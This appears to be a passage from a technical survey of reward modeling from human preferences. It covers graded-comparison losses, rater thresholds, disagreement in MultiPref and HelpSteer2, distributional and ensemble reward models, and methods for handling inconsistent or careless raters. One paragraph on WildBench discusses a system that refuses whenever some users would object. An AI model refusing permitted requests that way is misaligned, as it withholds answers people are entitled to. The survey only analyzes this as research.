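The penalty is necessary because, if every score difference falls in the correct segment, multiplying all scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss. A flexible model can put every difference in the correct segment when each pair has only one label. If the data kept conflicting labels for the same pair, no score difference could satisfy them all, and the disagreement would limit how large the scores and thresholds grow.

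Afsharrad and colleagues seem to have kept the pairs labeled 0, which NVIDIA removed from HelpSteer2. Their 8,677 training pairs and 448 test pairs add up to 9,125, the number of pairs in the dataset before the removal. In their model, 0 means "approximately equal", but each 0 comes from raters who disagreed about which response was better. The width of the middle segment therefore reflects how often raters disagreed, not how often they saw no difference.

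### A distribution over ratings

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses ordered categories in a different way. Its model predicts a probability for each possible rating of a single response, then calculates the chance that the chosen response gets a higher rating than the rejected one:

$$P(y_c\succ y_r)=\sum_{s}p(s\mid y_c)\sum_{t<s}p(t\mid y_r).$$

Training needs only plain comparisons, but an optional second method adds labels of good, normal or bad to tie the ratings to absolute quality. For a 32-billion-parameter model, these labels lowered average accuracy on four benchmarks from 74.2% to 73.9%, so their main benefit would be more meaningful ratings.

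The paper argues that the predicted distribution can represent disagreement among raters by having two peaks. This approach resembles the categorical version of distributional preference learning and has a similar weakness. With one winner per pair, the loss is lowest when all of the chosen response's probability is at the top rating and all of the rejected response's is at the bottom. Equal ratings count as a failure to predict the winner, so the loss also discourages ties. Two peaks would have to come from conflicting comparisons of the same or similar responses, and filtering tends to remove those comparisons.

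### When one rater's "slightly" is another's "much"

None of these models accounts for raters using the words differently. Plain comparisons remove a rater's offset and slope, but graded comparisons remove only the offset. In the opening section's example, raters A and C agree on the best and worst responses, but A scores them 60 points apart and C only 12. A might call the best response much better than the worst, while C might call it slightly better.

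Suppose half the labels come from a blunt rater, whose threshold for saying "much better" is a score difference of 1, and half from a cautious rater, whose threshold is 5. The table shows how often each rater would say "much better" and what a model with one shared threshold of 3 would predict.

| True difference | Blunt rater | Cautious rater | Both together | Shared threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
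| 1 | 50% | 2% | 26% | 12% |
| 3 | 88% | 12% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 98% | 50% | 74% | 88% |

The shared threshold falls halfway between the two raters' thresholds, so it fits neither rater. The combined labels also change more gradually with the score difference than the model predicts. Training can fit them better by shrinking the score differences to about half their true size, as if the raters were less consistent than they are. But the same scores also predict which response people prefer. A difference of 3 means that 95% of people prefer the better response, while a difference of 1.5 means that only 82% do, so the model has to compromise between predicting which response people prefer and how strongly they prefer it.

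The shift test described earlier does not cover this problem. Afsharrad and colleagues say it represents raters who consistently use the wrong thresholds, but they moved each label up or down at random, whereas a rater who always exaggerates moves every label away from 0.

If a blunt rater judges all the coding answers and a cautious rater judges all the travel advice, using the same thresholds for both raters will make the model learn larger score gaps for code. The order within each pair stays correct, but reinforcement learning will then give more weight to coding prompts.

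In HelpSteer3, Scale AI's raters judged the general, science and code pairs, and their labels cluster near −2 and +2. Another company, Translated, supplied the multilingual raters, whose labels cluster near 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. Comparing HelpSteer3 with HelpSteer2 shows that neither the company nor the source of the prompts alone explains the pattern.

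| Data | Raters from | Prompts from | Labels cluster near |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Scale AI | ShareGPT | 0 |
| HelpSteer3, general and science | Scale AI | WildChat | −2 and +2 |
| HelpSteer3, code | Scale AI | ShareGPT | −2 and +2 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | 0 |

NVIDIA trained its HelpSteer3 reward models with the scaled loss, which gives more weight to pairs with stronger labels. If Scale AI's raters simply chose stronger labels for similar differences in quality, their pairs received too much weight.

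The many-facet Rasch model, which Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied to summaries, gives each rater separate thresholds for ratings. A developer could do the same for graded comparisons by replacing $\zeta_k$ with $\zeta_{jk}$ for rater j. This requires each rater's own judgments, because an averaged label mixes several people's thresholds. HelpSteer3 has three to five judgments per pair but only about 20 to 30 per rater, so estimates of six thresholds for each rater would be unreliable without shrinkage. A simpler version would give each rater one multiplier that scales a shared set of thresholds.

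Individual judgments would also help to separate differences in word choice from real differences in quality. Suppose Scale AI's raters split 90 to 10 over which response is better on pairs they typically call "much better", and Translated's raters split the same way on pairs they typically call "slightly better". If both groups are equally consistent, the score difference is about 2.2 for both sets of pairs, and the groups differ only in how large a difference they require before using the stronger label.

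## Disagreement hidden by a single score in MultiPref

Averaging the labels for a pair of responses hides whether the raters agreed. Zhang and colleagues worked with the creators of HelpSteer2 and MultiPref to release every rater's individual judgments. In MultiPref, raters compare two answers to a prompt and mark one as significantly or slightly better, or declare a tie. The researchers used both datasets to check whether disagreement among raters can be detected in the output of a reward model that returns one score per response.

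| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | about 10,000 | about 12,000 |
| Raters per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Raters in total | 189 | about 1,000 |
| Agreement (weighted kappa) | 0.268 | 0.389 |
| Pairs with diverging preferences | 39% | 24% |

A pair counts as having diverging preferences if raters prefer different responses, but the researchers left out pairs where every judgment was a tie or a slight preference. HelpSteer2's preferences come from its ratings, with a one-point difference counted as a slight preference and a larger one as a significant preference. The 39% and 24% are only roughly comparable because the two datasets record preferences differently.

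### What divided the raters

Zhang and colleagues read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement in four classes. Three of them then labeled 50 more pairs from each dataset to test the list. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | The responses answer different readings of the prompt | 20% | 22% |
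| Response style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
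| Errors | Mistakes and invented content | 14% | 24% |

For example, one prompt asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response lists things to consider in 356 words, while the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Another prompt tells the system to pretend to be a database server. One response describes how robust and scalable the server is, and the other displays a command line and waits for input.

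Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes and interpretations, not from rater error. The evidence is indirect, because they inferred the causes from the text instead of asking the raters. A disagreement that looks like a difference in taste about length could also come from a careless rater picking at random between a long response and a short one.

People who disagree about which response is better may still find both acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three Malaysian participants judge whether each of three responses to 107 prompts was acceptable. For 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses, so picking one winner would discard a response that most participants accepted. But participants accepted responses 65% of the time. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, a majority would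 still have accepted at least two responses for about 80% of the prompts, so the result may show only that the participants were easy to satisfy.

### Similar gaps for agreed and divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using either the majority's label for each pair or every rater's label as a separate example. They measured how strongly each model favored one response in about 500 held-out pairs per dataset. For Bradley-Terry models, the measure is the predicted share of people who prefer the response the model scores higher, so it is never below 50%.

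| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, every label | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, every label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Mostly ties | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Divided | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Strongly divided | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

In agreed pairs, no rater rejected the majority's choice. In strongly divided pairs, some raters significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other. On MultiPref, the models favored one response about as strongly in divided pairs as in agreed ones, and slightly more so in strongly divided pairs. On HelpSteer2, the predictions were only 3 or 4 percentage points lower for divided pairs than for agreed ones.

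Squared error gave a similar result on HelpSteer2. With every label, the average gap was 0.68 points for agreed pairs, 0.57 for divided pairs and 0.69 for strongly divided pairs. With majority labels, the gaps were 0.81, 0.71 and 0.83. Another version of the paper gives larger gaps for majority labels, including the 1.57 points for agreed pairs quoted in the squared-error section, so it is uncertain how much majority labels widen the gaps.

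These results are unsurprising for models trained on majority labels, because a 4–0 vote and a 3–1 vote become the same label. But a Bradley-Terry model trained on every label should be able to distinguish the two, because its loss is lowest when the predicted share matches the vote, as in the 60/40 example.

| Vote | Best predicted share | Best score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 100% | No upper limit |
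| 3–1 | 75% | 1.1 |
| 2–2 | 50% | 0 |

Training on every label made the MultiPref model less confident, but about equally on agreed and divided pairs. The predicted share fell by 12 percentage points on agreed pairs and 14 on divided ones.

The small number of votes per pair is one likely reason, though the experiment does not establish the cause. If 75% of people prefer a response, four random raters will be unanimous 32% of the time and split evenly 21% of the time. Many pairs in the agreed and divided groups therefore have similar levels of disagreement in the wider population.

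The test pairs are also new to the model, so it has to predict the split from the text. Suppose longer answers win 67% of comparisons in the training data. A model that can't tell when raters disagree about length will predict 67% both for pairs where everyone wants more detail and for pairs where half the raters find it tedious.

The measure itself may also hide a difference. It always uses the predicted share for the response the model favors, so random errors in the scores look like confidence. If the true score gap is zero and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.9, the average predicted share is still about 66%.

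A developer can't treat a large score gap as a sign that people agree. Nor can they treat a language model judge's choice of a winner as one. On MultiPref, Zhang and colleagues' judge named a winner in 73.1% of pairs where annotators agreed and 73.8% of pairs where they disagreed.

### Margins based on the degree of agreement

One remedy keeps a single score per response but demands a larger gap when people agree. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, use the margin loss from the previous section but base the margin on a vote instead of one rater's degree of preference. If v of n voters prefer the first response, the margin is

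$$m=\frac{|v-n/2|}{n/2}.$$

A 10–0 vote gives a margin of 1, a 9–1 vote gives 0.8 and a 5–5 vote gives 0.

Even when annotators are evenly split, this loss favors a larger lead for the response labeled the winner rather than equal scores, because with a margin of 0 it is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. When the two scores are equal, the gradient toward a larger lead is 0.5 for a 5–5 vote and 0.73 for a 10–0 vote. Training on the vote shares would give a gradient of zero there for the 5–5 vote.

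Collecting many votes for existing datasets would be expensive, so Padmakumar and colleagues sampled ten judgments per pair from a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. For each of 150 test pairs, they asked three people to estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each response. The table shows how well the reward models' predictions correlated with the average estimates.

| Test pairs | Ordinary loss | With margins |
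|---|---|---|
| Prompts with one correct answer (44 pairs) | 0.802 | 0.799 |
| Prompts with several correct answers (106 pairs) | 0.572 | 0.626 |
| Datasets used in training (100 pairs) | 0.734 | 0.749 |
| Other datasets (50 pairs) | 0.377 | 0.488 |

The margins helped most where people are likely to disagree and on unfamiliar data. On prompts with several correct answers, the average error in the predicted share also fell, from 26 to 23 percentage points. But the test set is small, and a correlation near 0.4 on 50 pairs has a standard error of about 0.12. The votes also came from sampling one language model repeatedly, and its uncertainty may not match the range of people's opinions. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on this is mixed.

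### Predicting a mean and a variance

Zhang and colleagues instead predict a bell curve for each response, with a mean μ and a standard deviation s, as in distributional preference learning. They make two changes to that method. They use ties and degrees of preference, and they allow for the fact that a person's scores for two similar responses tend to rise and fall together. The difference between a rater's scores for responses A and B then follows

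$$\mathcal N\bigl(\mu_A-\mu_B,\;s_A^2+s_B^2-2\rho s_As_B\bigr).$$

During training, the correlation ρ is the share of raters who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1. The model treats the pair as a tie if the difference is between −0.5 and 0.5. A difference from 0.5 to 1.5 means A is slightly better, and one above 1.5 means A is significantly better. The matching negative ranges mean the same for B. Training brings the predicted probabilities of the five labels close to the shares of raters who chose them.

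The table shows the predictions for two pairs in which A's mean is 1 point higher but the score differences have different standard deviations.

| Standard deviation | A significantly | A slightly | Tie | B slightly | B significantly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 38% | 24% | 6% | 1% |
| 3 | 43% | 13% | 13% | 11% | 20% |

With the wider spread, strong preferences for both responses become common. A large share of raters on both sides therefore tells the model to widen the curves, while a large share of ties tells it to narrow them. To find divided pairs, the researchers compute

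$$|\mu_A-\mu_B|-\lambda(s_A+s_B),$$

with λ chosen on separate data. A low value means that the two curves overlap heavily, so people probably disagree.

### Predicting the whole distribution of ratings

When raters score responses individually, a model can predict the share who would give each rating from 1 to 5, without assuming a bell curve. If $p_k$ is the observed share of raters who gave rating k, and $q_k$ is the predicted share, the loss is

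$$\sum_{k=1}^{5}p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

For the ratings 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, the best predicted distribution is 40% for a 1, 20% for a 3 and 40% for a 5. For five ratings of 3, it is 100% for a 3. Under squared error, as shown earlier, the best prediction is 3 in both cases. Zhang and colleagues use the average of the predicted distribution to rank responses and the joint probability of a 1 and a 5 to detect disagreement.

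The next table compares these models with the single-score ones. Pair accuracy counts every rater's label. Detection is the AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random divided pair as more divisive than a random undivided pair, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For single-score models, the researchers treated a smaller gap between the two responses' scores as a sign of disagreement.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
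|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Squared error, majority labels | – | – | 66.9% | 0.488 |
| Squared error, every label | – | – | 67.5% | 0.481 |
| Bell curve, wins and losses only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Bell curve, ties and degrees | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
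| Rating distribution | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The bell-curve model with ties and degrees matched the best single-score model's accuracy on both datasets and detected disagreement better. Predicting the rating distribution gave the best detection on HelpSteer2 but lowered accuracy by up to 2.5 percentage points. Each test set contains only about 70 strongly divided pairs, so each detection figure has a standard error of roughly 0.04. The evidence that predicting a spread detects disagreement better than a single score is therefore stronger than the evidence that one method of predicting a spread is better than the other.

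A detection rate of 0.648 is too low to classify individual pairs reliably, but it may be enough to find the most divisive prompts in a large set. Zhang and colleagues applied the rating-distribution model to WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests on which a language model judges the answers. Of the 50 prompts ranked most divisive, 8 were underspecified and 21 had some answers that complied and others that refused. The benchmark's judge preferred the complying answer in all 21. A system designed to refuse whenever some users would object would therefore lose points on these prompts, even though people disagree about the right answer.

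### Why comparisons cannot fix the spread

The bell-curve model did much worse when trained only on wins and losses than when trained on ties and degrees. This may be partly because of the limit described earlier for distributional preference learning, that the votes on a pair determine only the ratio of the gap between the means to the combined spread. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that every predicted share stays the same if you add the same number to every mean, or if you multiply every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number.

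Neither change would alter the ranking of responses, even if a developer ranked them by a low percentile. In practice, a response's spread is also hard to estimate because most responses appear in only one pair. Zhang and colleagues' fixed boundaries help because doubling both the gap and the spread would change the predicted share of ties.

Fang and colleagues add two yes-or-no labels for individual responses, called anchors. They record whether a response's quality exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$, which amounts to rating it bad, normal or good. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities of exceeding the two thresholds, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the corresponding positions on a standard bell curve, then

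$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad \mu=\tau_1+s\,z_1.$$

Two equations determine the two unknowns. In this invented example, the thresholds are −1 and 1.

| Response | Above −1 | Above 1 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 84% | 50% | 1 | 2 |
| Second | 98% | 50% | 1 | 1 |

Half of people call each response good, but more people call the first one bad, so its scores must be more spread out. A single threshold would not be enough to show this, because knowing only that half of people put a response above 1 fixes its mean at 1 but allows any spread.

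The training loss is the loss on the vote shares plus λ times the loss on the anchor labels, where λ is a weight the developer chooses. Fang and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true means and standard deviations given enough data of both kinds, under assumptions about how smoothly quality and disagreement vary.

### Anchor labels from other models

Preference datasets rarely include such labels, so Fang and colleagues took them from an existing reward model, Skywork, or from DeepSeek language models acting as judges. They set the thresholds at a low and a high quantile of the resulting scores. The table shows the pair accuracy of reward models based on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. PPE-P is a benchmark of human preferences.

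| Reward model | Trained on MultiPref: RewardBench | Trained on MultiPref: PPE-P | Trained on HelpSteer3: RewardBench | Trained on HelpSteer3: PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry on vote shares | 71.7% | 59.3% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Bell curve, no anchors | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| Bell curve with anchors | 80.4% | 58.2% | 83.8% | 61.4% |

Anchors raised accuracy on RewardBench by 4 to 9 percentage points over Bradley-Terry training. On PPE-P, they made little difference, and accuracy was slightly lower with MultiPref. Some of the gain may come from copying a stronger judge rather than from a better estimate of disagreement, since the models without anchors were trained without the judge's labels. A fairer comparison would train a single-score model on the same labels.

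These labels also don't directly measure disagreement among people. The formulas require the share of people who would put a response above each threshold, but one judge gives only a single yes or no. The model can estimate a share only by pooling similar responses, so a wide predicted spread may mean that the judge's ratings are hard to predict rather than that people disagree. HelpSteer2's individual ratings could provide human anchors instead, such as the shares of raters who gave a response at least a 3 and at least a 5.

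Without anchors, the predicted means and standard deviations were strongly correlated. Anchors weakened the correlation, which is consistent with separating quality from disagreement but does not show that the spread tracks real disagreement. The spread still helped in choosing responses. When Fang and colleagues ranked responses by a lower percentile of their predicted scores, a separate, larger reward model scored the selected responses higher. In reinforcement learning, the models with anchors also continued to perform well, while the bell-curve model without anchors soon got worse. But the larger reward model also gives each response a single score, so neither test shows whether people with different preferences were better served.

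### Several reward models that vote

A developer can also represent disagreement with several reward models, each with its own ranking. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, give model j a weight $\alpha_j$, with the weights adding up to 1. The predicted share of people who prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is the total weight of the models that score it higher:

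$$\hat p(x,y_1,y_2)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j\,\mathbf 1\bigl[r_j(x,y_1)>r_j(x,y_2)\bigr].$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The set of models is pairwise calibrated if these shares match the true shares, and its error is the average squared difference between the two.

In the earlier example with responses X, Y and Z, 60% of people prefer X to Y, 60% prefer X to Z and 90% prefer Y to Z. No single Bradley-Terry model can reproduce all three shares. A weighted combination of three reward models can reproduce them if the first ranks the responses X > Y > Z with a weight of 0.6, the second Y > Z > X with a weight of 0.3 and the third Z > Y > X with a weight of 0.1.

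Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of models needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. A small set can be enough because, if a developer could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen people, the expected squared error on any pair would be at most 1/(4k). With 25 people, that bound is 0.01, or a typical error of 10 percentage points, however large the population. Halpern and colleagues also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard, even for a single prompt with known vote shares.

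The practical method adds one model at a time. It trains the first on the vote shares with squared error, and each later one on the vote shares minus the current prediction. If the existing models all favor a response that won only 3–1, that difference is 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, which pushes the next model toward the minority's choice. The method adjusts the weights after each addition.

On MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and two other datasets, sets of two to four models had a lower error than any single reward model could achieve, and the gains tapered off at about six models. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because a single model can only predict that 0% or 100% of raters will prefer a response. In Halpern and colleagues' version of MultiPref, raters sided with the majority 63% of the time on average, so any single model must have an average squared error of at least 0.137. Two models with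 exactly opposite rankings would predict an even split for every pair, which is useless, but their average squared error would be at most 0.065.

Measuring the error accurately also requires more than a few votes. With four raters and an evenly split population, chance alone adds 0.0625 to the measured error, even if the models are perfectly calibrated. Halpern and colleagues do not report pair accuracy because they consider it meaningless when the goal is to match the split rather than predict the majority's choice.

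After training a separate language model on each reward model, a developer could show users several answers, let them choose a model, or pick a model at random according to the weights. But matching the votes on every pair does not guarantee the right mix of answers. Suppose half the population ranks three responses X, Y, Z and the other half ranks them Z, Y, X. Every pair splits evenly, and nobody ranks Y first. If instead one half ranks them Y, X, Z and the other half ranks them Z, X, Y, every pair still splits evenly, but half the population ranks Y first. To tell these populations apart, a developer would have to ask raters to choose the best of all three responses.

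## Inconsistent and careless raters

Reward models that predict a spread of scores, or use voting, treat every dissenting label as someone's opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some ratings record no settled opinion. They draw on a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

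### From non-attitudes to genuine preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues place ratings on a spectrum from non-attitudes, which carry no information about a rater's values, to genuine preferences, which carry the most. In PRISM, they found 44 cases where one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to identical responses from the same model to the same prompt. They sorted these cases, which had an average gap of 35 points, into four kinds.

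| Kind of rating | What it reveals about the rater's values | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Nothing | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Measurement artifact | Nothing, because the rater misread the response or the task | A response that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Constructed preference | Something, but it depends on what the rater notices at the time | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
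| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | A response agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

The counts depend on the researchers' judgment of which content could support a preference. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but such content was one of the signs they used to identify non-attitudes. They also looked only at inconsistent ratings, so finding a single genuine preference does not mean that genuine preferences are rare. PRISM's raters often scored several responses side by side, so some of the inconsistency may have arisen because the same greeting appeared next to better alternatives on one occasion than on another.

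### How common inconsistency is

To estimate how often raters contradict themselves, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart. They found 136 such pairs out of 683 in PRISM (20%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36%), whose harm ratings run from 0 to 100.

The PRISM figure probably overstates the problem. Only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical responses, so in the rest the rater may have had good reason to give different scores. Ghafouri and colleagues do not report how many identical responses received consistent scores, so the 44 clearest cases cannot be used to calculate a rate.

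They also report that the median PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on 56% of similar pairs. That figure seems to come from a much wider search, which matched about 44,000 pairs by their prompts and found 55% of them inconsistent. Since several models answered each opening prompt, many of those pairs may simply contain a good answer and a bad one.

### Error that does not average out

Inconsistent ratings do little lasting damage if their errors cancel. PluriHarms includes three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged to be the same request in different words, and these pairs show when errors cancel.

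| Request | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 points | Mean harm, first wording | Mean harm, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Reverse-engineering an app | 22% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Overriding a reactor's safety controls | 24% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

About as many raters changed their scores sharply for the app as for the reactor. The increases and decreases nearly canceled for the app but left a gap of 15 points for the reactor, which more raters of the same kind would not remove. However, one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some raters may have had a reason to find the first reactor prompt more dangerous.

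Careless raters also push the average in one direction. Suppose careful raters give a response 80 on average, but 20% of raters always answer 50. A model trained with squared error learns

$$0.8\times 80+0.2\times 50=74 .$$

Collecting ten times as many ratings would only make the estimate of 74 more precise. If the 20% instead pick numbers at random between 0 and 100, their answers average 50, the middle of the scale, rather than the careful raters' opinion, so the model again learns 74. The error averages out to zero only if each person's ratings vary around what that person really thinks.

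The median is less affected. The table assumes that the careful raters' scores follow a bell curve around 80 with a standard deviation of 10.

| The other 20% of raters | Learned mean | Learned median |
|---|---|---|
| Make random errors around 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Always answer 50 | 74 | 76.8 |
| Answer at random from 0 to 100 | 74 | 78.2 |

A response that careful raters score 20 has a learned mean of 26, so the gap between the two responses shrinks from 60 points to 48, but their order stays the same. As with strict raters, this holds only if careless raters are spread evenly across the responses. If they make up 40% of the raters on one batch and none on another, responses that deserve 80 will average 68 in the first batch and 80 in the second.

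### Filtering out inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues find that inconsistency in PluriHarms is directional, because less consistent raters also see less harm. For this analysis they measured inconsistency in another way. Three language models sorted the prompts into harm themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and the researchers kept the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and each theme with at least five prompts, they calculated

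$$\text{inconsistency ratio}=\frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of as many of the rater's scores drawn at random}} .$$

A ratio well below 1 means the rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme. A ratio of 1 means the scores within a theme vary as much as a random selection of that rater's scores.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent raters flips the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts and moves mean ratings by over 13 points. Their detailed results suggest smaller effects. The 13 points are the difference in mean rating between the more and less consistent halves of the raters, so dropping the less consistent half would move the overall mean by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

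The flipped labels come from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and labeled the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Drawing only from the consistent half of raters changed the labels of 17 prompts compared with drawing from all raters, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed 11. If the simulation used all 150 PluriHarms prompts, 17 flips would be 11% and the two counts combined would be 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the published figure may combine them.

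### Whether the filter removes error or opinions

The study has no control that removes the same number of raters at random. Such a control would probably not change the finding about mean ratings, since the 13-point difference is more than five times its standard error, but it matters more for the flipped labels. If 55 of 100 raters call a prompt harmful, a random half of the 100 will lack a harmful majority about a fifth of the time, so some of the 17 labels might have flipped under random removal too.

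A random control would still not show whether the filter removes error or people with different views. The inconsistency ratio does not measure whether a rater would give the same answer again. Suppose a theme has five prompts of increasing severity. One rater gives them all 90 and has a ratio of 0. Another gives them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and would repeat those scores exactly next week. If the second rater's scores on other themes are spread just as widely, their ratio is about 1, and the filter treats their careful distinctions as noise.

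The correlation between a rater's ratio and mean harm rating is −0.65, so filtering out raters with high ratios also removes many of the most lenient ones. A more informative control would remove equally lenient raters with low ratios. If that flipped as many labels, leniency would explain the result better than inconsistency.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio. The filter is therefore unlikely to single out a demographic group, but it could still remove people who share a more permissive idea of harm. They acknowledge that it is still an open question whether the filter would improve a reward model.

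Repeating items would test consistency more directly. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest making 5% to 8% of each rater's items repeats, with 15 to 20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, 5% repetition adds $250 to the cost of a $5,000 project. They also recommend letting raters answer "unsure" so that people without an opinion do not have to invent one.

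### Estimating scores and reliability together

Developers can also reduce the influence of unreliable raters during training instead of removing them first. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate item scores and rater reliability from the same comparisons, without any test questions whose answers are known. Their method, BoRaEM, adds a reliability $\gamma_j$ for rater j to the Bradley-Terry formula:

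$$P(y_c\succ y_r\mid j)=\sigma\bigl(\gamma_j\,[r(y_c)-r(y_r)]\bigr),\qquad -1\le\gamma_j\le 1 .$$

| Reliability | Chance of choosing an item that leads by two points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 73% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −1 | 12% |

A rater with a reliability of 0 is flipping a coin, and one with a reliability of −1 tends to choose the worse item. The method starts by assuming that everyone has a reliability of 0.8. It then alternates between two steps, updating each rater's reliability while holding the scores fixed, and updating the scores while holding the reliabilities fixed. The first step sets

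$$\gamma_j=\frac{\sum_i d_i}{2\sum_i \kappa_i d_i^2},$$

where the sums cover rater j's comparisons, $d_i$ is the current lead of the item that the rater chose, and $\kappa_i$ is a positive weight calculated from the previous round. Choosing an item that trails makes $d_i$ negative and lowers the rater's reliability. In the second step, comparisons from more reliable raters count for more. In practice, Shejole and colleagues also pull each reliability toward 0, which has the greatest effect on people who have made few comparisons.

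They tested the method on two tasks with known answers: which of two faces belongs to the older person, and which of two passages is harder to read. The table shows how often each method ordered two items correctly.

| Method | Faces | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 79.0% | 68.0% |
| CrowdBT, a method from 2013 | 79.2% | 70.0% |
| BoRaEM | 79.2% | 69.6% |

The gain on faces is tiny, perhaps because the dataset's creators had already removed people who failed test questions. The method's advantage appeared when the researchers added artificial raters who answered at random, always favored one side of the screen or deliberately chose the wrong item. Even when these made up 44% of all raters, BoRaEM and two similar methods stayed accurate, while ordinary Bradley-Terry fitting became much worse. But ordinary fitting did better in simulations with no deliberately wrong raters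 and few comparisons per person, because it had fewer quantities to estimate.

Shejole and colleagues did not test the method on AI responses. Preference datasets would provide less information about each item, because most responses appear in only one pair, while each face in the study appeared in about 55 comparisons on average.

### When a minority looks unreliable

Faces have a true age, but two careful people can disagree about which response is better. BoRaEM gives each item one score for everyone, so it can represent that disagreement only as a difference in reliability.

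Suppose 80% of raters always prefer detailed answers and 20% always prefer brief ones. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training gives detailed answers a reward lead of log 4, or about 1.4, which correctly predicts the 80% share. BoRaEM could fit the choices better by giving the minority negative reliability. It would then treat each vote for a brief answer as evidence for the detailed one, which would increase the detailed answers' lead. Shejole and colleagues do not examine this case, but it follows from their formula.

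The comparisons alone cannot determine which group is reliable, because reversing the sign of every score and every reliability leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Starting everyone's reliability at 0.8 resolves the ambiguity, usually in favor of the majority. The problem is milder for people who disagree only about length, but their lower reliability would also reduce the weight of their judgments on factual accuracy, where they may be as careful as anyone else.

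Developers could use repeated items and items with a clear answer to tell these raters apart.

| Rater | Agrees with most others | Repeats the same answer | Correct when the answer is clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with common tastes | Usually | Usually | Usually |
| Careful, with unusual tastes | Less often | Usually | Usually |
| Always answers 50 | Depends on the item | Always | Rarely |
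| Answers at random | By chance | By chance | By chance |

Repeats alone would not catch the person who always answers 50. Clear items would, provided that their answers do not depend on taste.

### Changes in a rater's state

Using a single reliability value for a rater also assumes that the person judges the same way throughout the work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stress and repeated exposure to disturbing material could change what raters prefer. The same person would then judge differently at different times, unlike a rater who is consistently severe. They suggest that strained raters may increasingly favor responses that offer immediate emotional validation over those that move on to advice.

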